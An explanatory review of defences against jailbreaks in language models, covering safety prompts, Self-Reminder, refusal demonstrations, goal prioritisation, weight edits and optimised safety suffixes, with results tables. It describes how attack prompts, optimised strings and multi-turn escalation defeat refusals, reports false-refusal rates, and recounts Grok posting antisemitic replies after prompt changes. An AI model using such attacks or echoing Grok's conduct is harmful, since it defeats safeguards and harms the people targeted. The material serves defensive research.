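# Prompt-based and model-editing defences against harmful outputs from language models

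## Where a defence can act and how it is scored

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its output depends on the text it receives and on several billion stored numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developers set during training. Developers also train most models to refuse requests for help with crime, violence and other harms. That training has gaps, so researchers have looked for ways to add protection afterwards without retraining the whole model. Some methods add instructions to the text the model receives, and others change a small, chosen part of the weights.

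Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, give a mild example of a harmful request: a user asks where to sell stolen pieces of art. A refusal declines to help, perhaps with a reason. An attack prompt, or jailbreak, is text the user adds around the request to make the model comply, such as a role for it to play. In their tests, LLaMA2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, gave safe answers to 84% of plain harmful questions but only 44% of those inside an attack prompt. A defence should narrow that gap while still letting the model answer harmless questions on similar topics, such as how to check whether a painting was stolen.

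### What happens inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, around thirty in a model of 7 billion parameters, and each layer adds its output to them. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats.

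Each layer has two working parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the hidden state for "art" can take up the fact that "stolen" came just before it. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron; many papers call it the feed-forward layer) then processes each token's vector separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and writing h_(ℓ−1) for the hidden state that enters layer ℓ:

a_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attention(h_(ℓ−1))

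h_ℓ = a_ℓ + MLP(a_ℓ)

The MLP block matters most for weight edits. In its classic form it multiplies the incoming vector a by a first matrix, applies a simple non-linear function φ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix:

MLP(a) = φ(a W_K) W_V

Geva and colleagues, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), pointed out that this is almost the formula for a key-value memory, which retrieves the values whose keys resemble the input. Each column of W_K is a key k_i, and each row of W_V is a value v_i. The block compares the incoming vector with every key to get a coefficient m_i = φ(a · k_i), then returns the sum of the values weighted by their coefficients. They conjectured that each key responds to one or more patterns in the preceding text, and that its value favours the tokens that tend to follow those patterns. For example, if a key responded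 to talk of stolen goods, its value might make the model more likely to begin a refusal, or to list buyers.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents this reading of the block as one interpretation, but the arithmetic holds whatever the keys mean. Llama and Mistral models compute the coefficients with an additional matrix, but the final multiplication by W_V is the same. There are typically four times as many keys as numbers in the hidden state. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, which is common in 7-billion-parameter models, one W_V then holds about 67 million weights, or 1% of the total. Wang and colleagues chose to edit this matrix because it controls what the block finally adds to the hidden state. It is also the same for every input, whereas the coefficients change.

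### Changing the input and changing the weights

Write x for the user's message, y for the answer and W for all the weights. The model defines a probability for each possible answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P_W(y | x) = P_W(y_1 | x) × P_W(y_2 | y_1, x) × …

A safety prompt s is usually part of the system prompt, which the operator places before the user's message x. Adding s to the input means that the model draws its answer y from P_W(y | s, x) instead of P_W(y | x). A weight edit changes the model's weights from W to W′ = W + ΔW, where nearly all entries of ΔW are zero, and the model then draws its answer from P_W′(y | x).

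When s is in the input, attention carries information from its tokens into the hidden states of the user's tokens and of the answer. This changes which keys respond, but not what they retrieve. After an edit to a single W_V, the same text still produces the same coefficients m in that layer, but the output of the block shifts by m ΔW. The edit therefore affects any text whose coefficients are large where ΔW is large, whether or not the text is harmful. It can protect against harmful questions that were not used to build it, but it can also disturb answers to harmless ones. It may have little effect on an attack prompt that produces quite different coefficients.

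An operator can do both, which gives P_W′(y | s, x). Wang and colleagues' method edits weights and also appends a fixed instruction to every user query, so part of the protection they measured may come from the instruction.

Weight edits differ from ordinary fine-tuning and activation steering. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but it usually trains on many examples and lets large parts of the model change, whereas an edit changes only a part chosen for its link to one behaviour. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs.

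### Access, cost and removal

An operator who can reach a model only through a provider's interface cannot edit its weights. Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, give this as the main reason for defending at the level of the prompt. Their defence, which inserts punctuation into the user's text before the model receives it, ran on 33 open models without retraining any. Editing weights requires the weight files, and many editing methods also require hidden states or gradients (calculations of how each weight affects the output). In practice, only the developer and people who run open models themselves can use these methods.

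A safety prompt adds to the cost of every query, because the model has to process its tokens each time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists these models at $8 per million input tokens, so a 200-token safety prompt adds $0.0016 per query, or $1,600 per million queries. Providers charge less for repeated text that they can cache. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 lists cached text at a tenth of the normal input rate, which would reduce the $1,600 to about $160. An edit adds no cost per query, because the edited matrix is the same size as the original. Computing and testing the edit is a one-time cost.

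Prompts are easier to undo than model edits. The operator deletes the text, and the old behaviour returns with the next query. To reverse an edit, the owner of the weights restores a saved copy or subtracts the weight change ΔW.

Who else can remove the defence depends on where the model runs. A user of a hosted chatbot cannot delete its system prompt or access an edit to its weights, but the user's messages enter the same input as the prompt and can work against it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the safety prompt and remove an edit by further training. Reš and colleagues list fine-tuning among the threats that bypass the prompt layer entirely. If the unedited model is also public, anyone can use that instead, so editing an open model mainly protects services that choose to run the edited version.

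### What developers have documented

The safeguards described in the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, include several kinds of refusal training, content filters, classifiers that flag dangerous inputs and outputs, and probes that check the model's hidden states for warning signs. The Forum considered it an open question whether refusal training and similar methods are reliably robust.

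One safeguard in Claude Fable 5 came close to a targeted weight edit. When Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, it planned to make answers less useful to people building frontier language models. It would use methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", which users would not see at work, according to the original wording quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of added or selected weights, so it overlaps with weight editing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported an immediate outcry over the plan. By June 11 Anthropic had replaced it with classifiers that detect such requests and, in its apps, pass them to a weaker model and notify the user. The company also disclosed that early prototypes of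 the original safeguard had caused repeated reasoning failures.

The case is weak evidence that developers use weight edits against harmful text. Anthropic named three kinds of method without specifying which it had used, and its aim was to avoid helping other developers build powerful AI without adequate safeguards. Its later releases are evidence against edits, at least for the restrictions that separate one version of a model from another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that this public model and Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, have identical weights. The same is true of the November release, whose two versions differ only in how permissive their safeguards are, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Keeping the restrictions outside the weights lets one model serve both groups.

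### The scores

The basic measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test inputs that get a harmful answer:

attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ harmful test inputs

A lower attack success rate is safer. Some papers report its complement, the share of safe answers, under names such as defence success. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, a survey of attacks and defences by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), lists the attack success rate alongside toxicity scores and the number of queries or the time that an attack takes. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so an evaluation also has to report the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

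Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 in September 2026 show how the two move together. The company sent its models harmful requests, and harmless requests on sensitive subjects, across 16 policy areas in seven languages. It did so once without a system prompt and once with the prompt of its claude.ai chatbot. Converted into rates of harmful answers, the results are:

| Model | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai prompt | False refusals, no system prompt | False refusals, claude.ai prompt |
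|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For all four models, the prompt reduces harmful answers and increases false refusals. Anthropic credits the safety instructions in the prompt, but a product's system prompt also contains other text, and the test does not isolate the effect of the instructions. For Fable 5.1, the prompt prevents about 49 harmful answers per thousand harmful requests and adds 3 or 4 refusals per thousand harmless ones. Harmless questions about sensitive subjects may be far more common than harmful requests. If they outnumber harmful requests by more than about 14 to 1, the prompt causes more false refusals than it prevents harmful answers. It may still be worth using, because a harmful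 answer can do more damage than an unnecessary refusal.

It is hard to tell from the two rates alone whether a defence has made the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or just more likely to refuse any request. Discriminability (d′) measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of request, and the refusal threshold (c) measures its overall tendency to refuse.

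Weight edits call for further checks, because they remain active in conversations that have nothing to do with safety. General ability is the model's score on ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues used factual questions and the summarising of news articles, together with a fluency score that they compute from short word sequences in the answers. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. For a text of n tokens it is

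perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(t_i | t_1 … t_(i−1)) )

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. If perplexity rises after an edit, the edit has damaged something outside its target. A safety prompt cannot cause lasting damage, because it does not change the weights and its effect ends when the prompt is removed.

### Who decides what counts as harmful

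All these safety rates depend on how each answer is judged. Reš and colleagues describe three ways to judge them. Human readers are often the most accurate, but they are slow and expensive. Programs that search for set phrases, such as an apology, are cheap but unreliable, because a model can apologise and then give the harmful answer anyway. Most large studies therefore use another model as the judge.

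Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether answers are safe and reported an accuracy of about 97%. Its errors limit what the scores can show. If it erred equally often on safe and unsafe answers, a perfectly safe model would appear to have an attack success rate of about 3%, and a difference of a point or two between two good defences would mean little.

A safe-or-unsafe verdict also cannot record partial compliance, such as an answer that names no buyer for the stolen painting but explains how such sales work. Reš and colleagues had their judge score answers from 0 (no answer) to 10 (full compliance). They chose the judge by comparing 15 open models with five human raters on 1,104 answers. The best, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, was off by 1.42 points on average, and its rank correlation with the human consensus was 0.79. The human raters agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's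 alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement), so no judge could have matched all of them. Their scale gives 0 to any reply that contains no answer, so degenerate text, such as one word repeated, gets the same score as a clear refusal.

The strictness of the grading rule affects scores as much as the accuracy of the judge. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did somewhat worse than its predecessors, partly because it tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. Anthropic grades conservatively and flagged many such answers even where they discouraged the behaviour. A more lenient judge would have flagged fewer of the same answers. Attack success rates from studies with different judges are therefore a poor basis for rankings.

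Shared test sets remove some of the variation. Three recur throughout this literature:

- AdvBench is a collection of short, direct harmful instructions, which researchers often combine with attack prompts.
- HarmBench is a standard framework that pairs a set of harmful requests with many attack methods and a common judge.
- XSTest measures false refusal with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones on the surface, alongside truly unsafe ones for contrast.

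### Five steps of generalisation

A defence that works only on the examples used to build it is of little use. Suppose someone builds an edit from a single case, the stolen-art question inside one role-play, paired with a suitable refusal. Defence generalisation is the protection this edit gives against other harmful inputs, which can differ from the original in five ways.

The smallest step is a new question, where the user keeps the same role-play but asks how to sell a stolen bicycle. The next step, which can be much harder for a defence, is a new attack prompt around the original question about stolen art. One of the edits that Wang and colleagues tried on LLaMA2-7B-Chat gave 98% safe answers on the inputs used to build it and 97% when only the question changed, but 47% when only the attack prompt changed. Averaging the last two results would have hidden this weakness. Their benchmark,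 SafeEdit, scores the two changes separately and in combination.

A test on a new category of harm might move from stolen property to harassment. Success would suggest that the defence responds to something common to harmful requests in general, whereas success on a second question about theft might come from a link to that topic.

In a multi-turn conversation, the user may work towards the sale of the painting over ten messages, each innocent on its own. For its multi-turn tests of Fable 5.1, Anthropic had another Claude model play a user with a set persona, aims and tactics, and graded whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout the conversation. Reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Single-question tests cannot detect the second failure because the model has no earlier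 limit to relax.

The last step is a new language, because a defence built on English examples may not act on the same request in Hindi. Pooled results can hide this difference. Anthropic's headline rates combine Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. If each language supplied a seventh of the requests, the 5.33% of harmful answers from Fable 5.1 without a system prompt could come from a rate of 37% in one language and zero in the other six. That extreme is unlikely, but only separate figures for each language could rule it out.

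In all five steps, the test inputs are usually fixed in advance, but real attackers can adapt. Reš and colleagues distinguish an attacker who does not know that a defence exists, one who knows it exists but not its details, and one who knows the exact rule and can search for inputs that defeat it. They tested only the attacker who is unaware of the defence, and they do not claim robustness against one who knows the rule.

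## Safety prompts written by people

Hand-written safety prompts take four main forms:

| Form | What the model receives, in order |
|---|---|
| Safety system prompt | Instructions to be safe; the user's message |
| Self-Reminder | A reminder to be responsible; the user's message; a second reminder |
| Refusal demonstrations | One or more harmful requests, each followed by a refusal; the user's message |
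| Goal prioritisation | A rule ranking safety above helpfulness; a harmless request with an answer and a harmful one with a refusal; the user's message |

The safety system prompt is the simplest of these. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two short ones. One gives the model the role of a safe and harmless assistant, and the other gives it the task of responding safely. The researchers put the 520 AdvBench requests inside six attack prompts, three of which use role-play, and sent them to four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also tested one of the four, Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, in which it generates a chain of reasoning before the answer.

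Without a safety prompt, the attack success rate ranged from 13.5% to 48%. The role wording reduced it to between 1.2% and 9.2%, and the task wording to between 3.5% and 22.6%, which is good evidence that a short system prompt helps. The highest figure in each range came from the reasoning mode. The role wording did better in three of the five cases, but this is poor evidence that describing a role works better than describing a task, because both prompts also include an instruction to refuse harmful requests and the study has only one example of each.

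### The Self-Reminder experiment

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) introduced Self-Reminder in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. They noticed that many attack prompts of the time worked by putting ChatGPT into a special "mode", and reasoned that instructions placed around the user's whole message might take precedence over a mode set up inside it. The text before the message asks ChatGPT to be responsible, to avoid harmful or misleading content and to answer the query accordingly. The text after the message repeats the first two points. Later studies of safety prompts and weight edits often use Self-Reminder as a baseline.

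To test it, they collected 76 attack prompts from a public website, dropped two that needed manual work, and kept the 58 that succeeded more than 20% of the time against ChatGPT without a defence. They combined each prompt with ten harmful instructions, asking for misinformation or for help with scams, malicious software and similar harms. They ran the resulting 580 inputs five times. They used two automatic checks to judge the answers, and people settled the cases where the checks disagreed.

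The attack success rate fell from 67.2% to 19.3% for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), from 20.0% to 4.7% for GPT-4, and from 14.2% to 5.0% for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Vicuna, an open model of the same size as Llama 2, improved proportionally much less, from 86.7% to 69.6%. ChatGPT's starting rate was high partly because the researchers had discarded the attack prompts that rarely worked on it. Before-and-after comparisons within each model are therefore more reliable than comparisons between models.

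Both reminders together worked better than either alone, and the one before the message helped more than the one after it. Xie and colleagues also wrote two attacks that instruct the model to ignore any outer instructions, and the defence mostly still worked. It did badly against an attack spread over several steps. In a test where the attacker tried to extract people's email addresses, the reminder cut the success rate of a single attack prompt from 62.6% to 21.0%, but cut the multi-step version's rate only from 93.2% to 80.0%.

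The side effects seemed small, with scores on standard language tasks rising or falling by a few points. The largest loss, from 72.9% to 69.0%, came on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the reminder, ChatGPT chose "neither", the cautious answer, more often. None of these tasks contains harmless questions that sound harmful, so they don't measure false refusals.

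Xie and colleagues took their idea from psychology, where people use cues to hold themselves to an intention, but the effect is more simply explained by how models are trained. Developers train models both to refuse harmful requests and to follow instructions, and an attack prompt uses the instruction-following to suppress the refusal. A safety prompt adds a competing instruction to refuse. The model already refuses plain harmful questions readily, so the prompt doesn't have to teach it how to refuse or what counts as a crime.

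### Demonstrations of refusals

An operator can show the model the desired behaviour instead of describing it. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) placed one or two harmful requests, each with a refusal, before the user's message. The method relies on in-context learning, the tendency of language models to continue a pattern set by examples in their input. The examples don't have to be about the same subject as the user's request.

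They offer a simple mathematical account of why so few examples could be enough. Suppose the model's answers come from a mixture of two sources, a harmful one with probability distribution P_H and a safe one with distribution P_S:

P = λ P_H + (1 − λ) P_S

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the harmful source. Suppose also that any demonstrated refusal is at least e^Δ times as probable under the safe source as under the harmful one. Each refusal in the input is then evidence that the safe source is producing this conversation, and Bayes' rule gives the odds on the harmful source after k refusals:

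odds of harmful to safe ≤ (λ / (1 − λ)) × e^(−kΔ)

The odds of the harmful source shrink exponentially with the number of examples. Suppose, for illustration, that Δ is 1.5 and λ is 0.2. Two refusals then reduce the weight on the harmful source from 20% to about 1%. If λ is 0.8 instead, the same two refusals reduce the weight only to about 17%. A model that starts out more inclined to comply therefore needs more examples to become equally safe.

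The derivation relies on a strong assumption, that each source would answer a request the same way whatever came before it. It also implies that attackers can use the same method, since examples of compliance make the model more likely to comply. When an attacker supplied ten such examples, two examples of refusal reduced the attack success rate on Vicuna only from 87% to 56%.

Results against other attacks varied widely. One attack appends a string of characters that the attacker has optimised on other models. Two demonstrations of refusal cut its success rate from 60% to 4% on Vicuna with 7 billion parameters, and from 21% to 0% on Llama 2. When the attacker optimised the string directly against the defended model, the rate on Vicuna fell only from 95% to 75%. Another attack uses a second model to rewrite the request repeatedly. Its success rate fell from 26% to 2% on Llama 2, but only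 from 59% to 48% on Vicuna. Wei and colleagues drew both their demonstrations and their test requests from AdvBench, so the test requests were new but similar in style to the demonstrations, and the experiment does not show how the defence handles requests phrased in other ways.

Demonstrations look less useful when a good system prompt is already in place. In tests by Wang, Yang and colleagues, adding three refusal demonstrations raised the attack success rate by an average of 0.9 points with the role wording and 4.0 points with the task wording across four test sets. The spread between cases was 5.4 points for both wordings, which is larger than either average. Wang, Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that demonstrations strengthen the role wording and weaken the task wording, but their fuller results support only the claim about the task wording. The clearest harm was to Qwen3-8B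 in its reasoning mode, where adding refusals to the role wording raised the AdvBench rate from 9.2% to 22.4%.

Their explanation is that extra text draws attention away from the task instruction. If length were the main cause, three refusals should do more damage than three shorter, harmless examples on topics such as capital cities. In two of the five cases the harmless examples did more damage, and on Qwen3-8B without reasoning they helped. The examples' content, or how each model handles examples, must also matter.

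### Ranking safety above helpfulness

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue that Self-Reminder stresses safety but doesn't tell the model what to do when safety and helpfulness conflict. Attack prompts create that conflict. Their own prompt states that safety comes first and gives two examples, a harmless request with a helpful answer and a harmful request with a refusal. In both, a short passage of reasoning about whether answering would break the rule comes before the answer. The model copies this format, and the operator can hide the reasoning from users.

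They combined 50 attack prompts with 20 harmful questions and compared the two defences on seven models of 2023. The attack success rates were:

| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | Goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 22.2% | 10.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% |
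| Vicuna, 13 billion | 64.5% | 51.6% | 20.8% |
| Vicuna, 33 billion | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% |

The classifier that judged the answers was right about 96% of the time, so the smallest gaps in the table mean little, but the large ones are convincing. They also persisted when the wording changed. ChatGPT's rate averaged 4.5% over seven variants of the prompt and was 7.8% against attacks written to reverse the ranking.

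It is less clear whether the ranking itself caused the improvement. Zhang and colleagues take the results to confirm that attacks succeed because models do not know which goal comes first. But their prompt differs from Self-Reminder in its examples and reasoning as well as its ranking. On ChatGPT, the attack success rate rose from 3.6% to 10.8% without the examples and to 10.5% without the reasoning. They do not report results for the ranking alone, which would test their hypothesis more directly.

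With the fuller prompt, the model also has to generate the reasoning for every query, and the smaller models gave worse answers to ordinary questions. A GPT-4 judge compared answers to 80 harmless questions with those of an older OpenAI model. Vicuna with 7 billion parameters won 72.5% of the comparisons without the defence and 50.0% with it, while GPT-4's win rate fell only from 96.3% to 92.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the loss to shorter answers, which the judge may rate lower.

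Developers soon built some of this protection into the models. Without a safety prompt, the attack success rate on the same test was 48.3% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 11.9% for the January 2024 version. Goal prioritisation reduced the later version's rate further, to 0.5%.

### Why the same words do less for some models

Vicuna stands out in all three of the 2023 studies. Its makers fine-tuned it from Meta's Llama for conversation, without much emphasis on safety. Xie and colleagues suggest that a reminder can only bring back values that a model has already learned in training. In the mixture above, Vicuna starts with a large λ, and a general appeal to responsibility reduces it only slightly.

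Poor instruction-following is another possible reason, and the three sizes of Vicuna help to separate the two. If it were the only obstacle, any safety prompt should work better on the larger versions. Self-Reminder did not work better with size, cutting the attack success rate by 24% of its starting value on the smallest Vicuna, 20% on the middle one and 17% on the largest. Goal prioritisation cut it by 39%, 68% and 72%. The short reminder probably depends on refusal behaviour that Vicuna largely lacks, whereas the longer prompt supplies a worked example of a refusal and a procedure, which a more capable model can follow.

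In a small 2025 comparison, a researcher tested how far system prompts can make up for missing safety training when nobody is attacking the model. The same prompts were given to two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B had little safety training, while RealSafe-R1-8B had a further round of it. The prompts ranged from a few sentences on being helpful, honest and harmless to about thirty lines of detailed rules. On 200 plainly harmful requests, every prompt greatly increased the DeepSeek model's refusals. The best prompts brought it within 5% of the safety-trained model, with far fewer false refusals, but none fully matched that model.

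The result is consistent with Vicuna's poor performance if the difficulty lies in the attack prompts. A model with little safety training can refuse a plain request when the operator asks it to and the user gives no opposing instruction. If the user does give one, the model has less trained refusal behaviour to counteract it. The comparison doesn't show whether this explanation is correct, because it included no attacks and ran each test only three times. The two models also derive from different base models, Qwen and Llama, so they differed in more than safety training.

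### Fine-tuning without the prompt, deploying with it

Many companies fine-tune a chat model for their own task before deploying it, and this can weaken refusals even when the new data is harmless. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), Lyu, Zhao and colleagues found that it is safer to leave the safety prompt out of the training examples and add it only when the model is in use. This departs from the standard practice of keeping the format the same in training and in use.

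In their main experiment, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, for six passes through the data. They did this once with Meta's recommended safety prompt before every problem and once without it, then tested each model with and without the prompt. They repeated everything with three random seeds. To measure safety, they wrote DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct harmful requests from four categories in which fine-tuned models had done badly. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so partial compliance was treated as safe.

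| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt in use | Mathematics problems solved | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | No | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| Not fine-tuned | Yes | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| No | No | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Yes | No | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| No | Yes | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Using the safety prompt both during and after fine-tuning gave the worst result, even compared with never using it. Adding it only after fine-tuning kept harmful answers near 1% but lowered the mathematics score by 3.5 points. Self-Reminder and refusal demonstrations followed the same pattern. The model gave harmful answers to 21.5% of the requests when Self-Reminder was used both during and after fine-tuning, and to 0.2% when it was used only after. For a refusal demonstration, the figures were 27.6% and 0.4%.

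The probable reason is that, when the safety prompt comes before every mathematics problem, the training examples always follow it with a direct, helpful answer and never with a refusal. The model therefore learns to answer when the prompt is present. If fine-tuning omits the prompt, the link between the prompt and refusal stays closer to what the original developer trained.

Two further results support this account. Models fine-tuned with one safety prompt and deployed with a differently worded one also became less safe, as expected if the learned association extends to similar texts. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned with a plain template and tested with another that had no safety instructions, harmful answers rose to 20.5%, so a change of format was not enough by itself. The protection came from the safety prompt, provided that fine-tuning had not weakened its effect. The researchers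 note that the mechanism is not yet well understood.

The advantage also held for other models and data, though its size varied. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on the same mathematics problems, the rate of harmful answers was 27.0% with the prompt present during both fine-tuning and use, and 4.5% with it present only during use. For Llama 2 fine-tuned on OpenOrca, a broad set of instructions, the rates were 21.5% and 2.5%. The gap was much smaller for medical conversations, where the rates were 3.8% and 1.5%.

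An alternative is to mix refusals into the fine-tuning data. Adding 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses lowered the rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm4 to 2.5%, even when the safety prompt was used during both fine-tuning and use. However, those examples resembled the test requests. On 100 harmful requests written to look like mathematics problems, the same model still gave harmful answers to 12%, compared with 4% for a model fine-tuned with the extra examples but given the safety prompt only during use.

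Fine-tuning Llama 2 without its safety prompt, then adding the prompt back in use, gave partial protection against an optimised attack. With the prompt in use, the attack succeeded 2% of the time before fine-tuning and 15.0% afterwards, compared with 23.7% when the prompt was also present during fine-tuning. The method preserves most refusals of direct requests.

### Grok in July 2025

A few lines of prompt can also quickly make a deployed chatbot's outputs more harmful, as happened with Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and replies to users' posts on the social network X. According to an xAI statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code that runs before the model added some outdated instructions to its input at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025.

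On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of the Nazi references came without prompting from users. The instructions were active for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline. In a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company stressed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

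xAI's engineers looked for the cause with ablations, tests that remove one element at a time, and traced the behaviour to three instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another asked it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. None of them requests hate speech. According to xAI, they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to follow earlier posts in a thread, hateful ones included, when it should have answered responsibly or declined. Attack prompts also exploit the fact that users' text shares the input with the operator's instructions, but here the operator had asked the model to imitate that text.

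xAI itself blamed the outdated lines, but they may not have been the only cause. The company had also changed Grok's published system prompt over the July 4 weekend. According to PolitiFact, the new prompt included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On July 8, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that users were already complaining of such a tilt.

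To correct the problem, xAI removed the outdated code, restructured the system around it and promised to publish the new prompt. It also removed the permission for politically incorrect claims from the prompt for Grok 3, the model then in use, although the prompt for its successor, Grok 4, allowed them if they were well supported, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*.

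Removing the lines from the prompt did not erase what Grok had already posted. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and answered "MechaHitler", by then a viral joke. xAI responded by changing the prompt again, adding a line that required answers to come from Grok's own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of earlier versions. Willison (2025) found the new line in the company's public code.

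## Safety prompts found by optimisation

Someone who writes a safety prompt by hand can try only a few wordings. A computer can try many thousands, as long as it has a score for comparing them. The usual score depends on how likely the model is to refuse. For a harmful request x, a safety prompt s and a suitable refusal r, the safety loss is

L_safe(s, x) = −log P_W(r | s, x)

The loss is close to zero when the model is almost certain to produce the refusal, and it grows as the refusal becomes less likely. The search looks for the s with the lowest total loss over a set of harmful requests.

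Trying every s is impossible, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 different texts of 20 tokens. With an open model, the program can use the gradient to estimate how much the loss would change if a different token stood at each position in s. The estimate is rough, so the program shortlists the most promising swaps, computes the exact loss for a random sample of them, keeps the best and repeats the process. The loss doesn't reward readable text, so the result is often a string of unrelated word fragments.

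### The min-max objective

Models with safety training already refuse most plain harmful requests, so the search has to include attack prompts. If it uses a fixed collection of them, it may find a text that works against those and little else. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, therefore put an attacker inside the search. Let A(x) be the request x inside an attack prompt A, and let t be the harmful answer that the attacker wants. Faced with the current safety prompt s, the attacker picks the available attack that makes this answer most likely:

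A_s = the A that minimises −log P_W(t | s, A(x))

The defender then looks for the safety prompt that makes refusal most likely under the attacker's choice:

s* = the s that minimises Σ L_safe(s, A_s(x)), summed over the requests x

"Min-max" means minimising the maximum harm an attacker can cause. This can favour a different prompt from minimising average harm. Suppose one safety prompt lets through 2% of requests under one attack and 40% under another, while a second prompt lets through 25% under each. The first has the lower average, but an attacker who can choose between the attacks will succeed 40% of the time, so the min-max objective favours the second. In practice, the program can consider only the attacks it has generated, so it fits the safety prompt to the worst one found so far.

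### Robust Prompt Optimization

Zhou and colleagues ran their search on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with 25 AdvBench requests and three classes of attack: optimised strings, rewriting of the request by a second model, and attack prompts written by people. Their safety prompt is a suffix of 20 tokens, which the operator places after the user's message. The program works as follows:

1. It adds the current suffix to each request.
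2. Every 50 steps, it generates new optimised strings and new rewrites against the current suffix. It then applies whichever attack makes the harmful answer most likely.
3. It uses the gradient to shortlist 256 replacement tokens for each position in the suffix, tests 64 candidate suffixes and keeps the one with the lowest safety loss.
4. It stops after 500 steps, which takes a few hours.

The suffix also protected models that were not used in the search. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests with standard attacks, the success rate of the rewriting attack fell from 50% to 6% on GPT-4, from 76% to 6% on GPT-3.5 and from 82% to 16% on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. Attacks using optimised strings stopped working on all six models tested.

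The suffix was much less effective against attack prompts written by people, even though the search had included them. It reduced their success rate on Vicuna only from 79% to 70%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because Vicuna lacks safety training. Another likely reason is that these prompts never succeeded on Llama 2, so a search on that model had little room to improve the defence against them.

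HarmBench was a harder test, with 400 requests and six attacks, four of which the search had not used. Averaged separately for familiar and new attacks, the attack success rates were:

| Model | Familiar attacks, no defence | Familiar attacks, with suffix | New attacks, no defence | New attacks, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 58% | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 21% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
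| GPT-3.5 | 39% | 19% | 21% | 18% |
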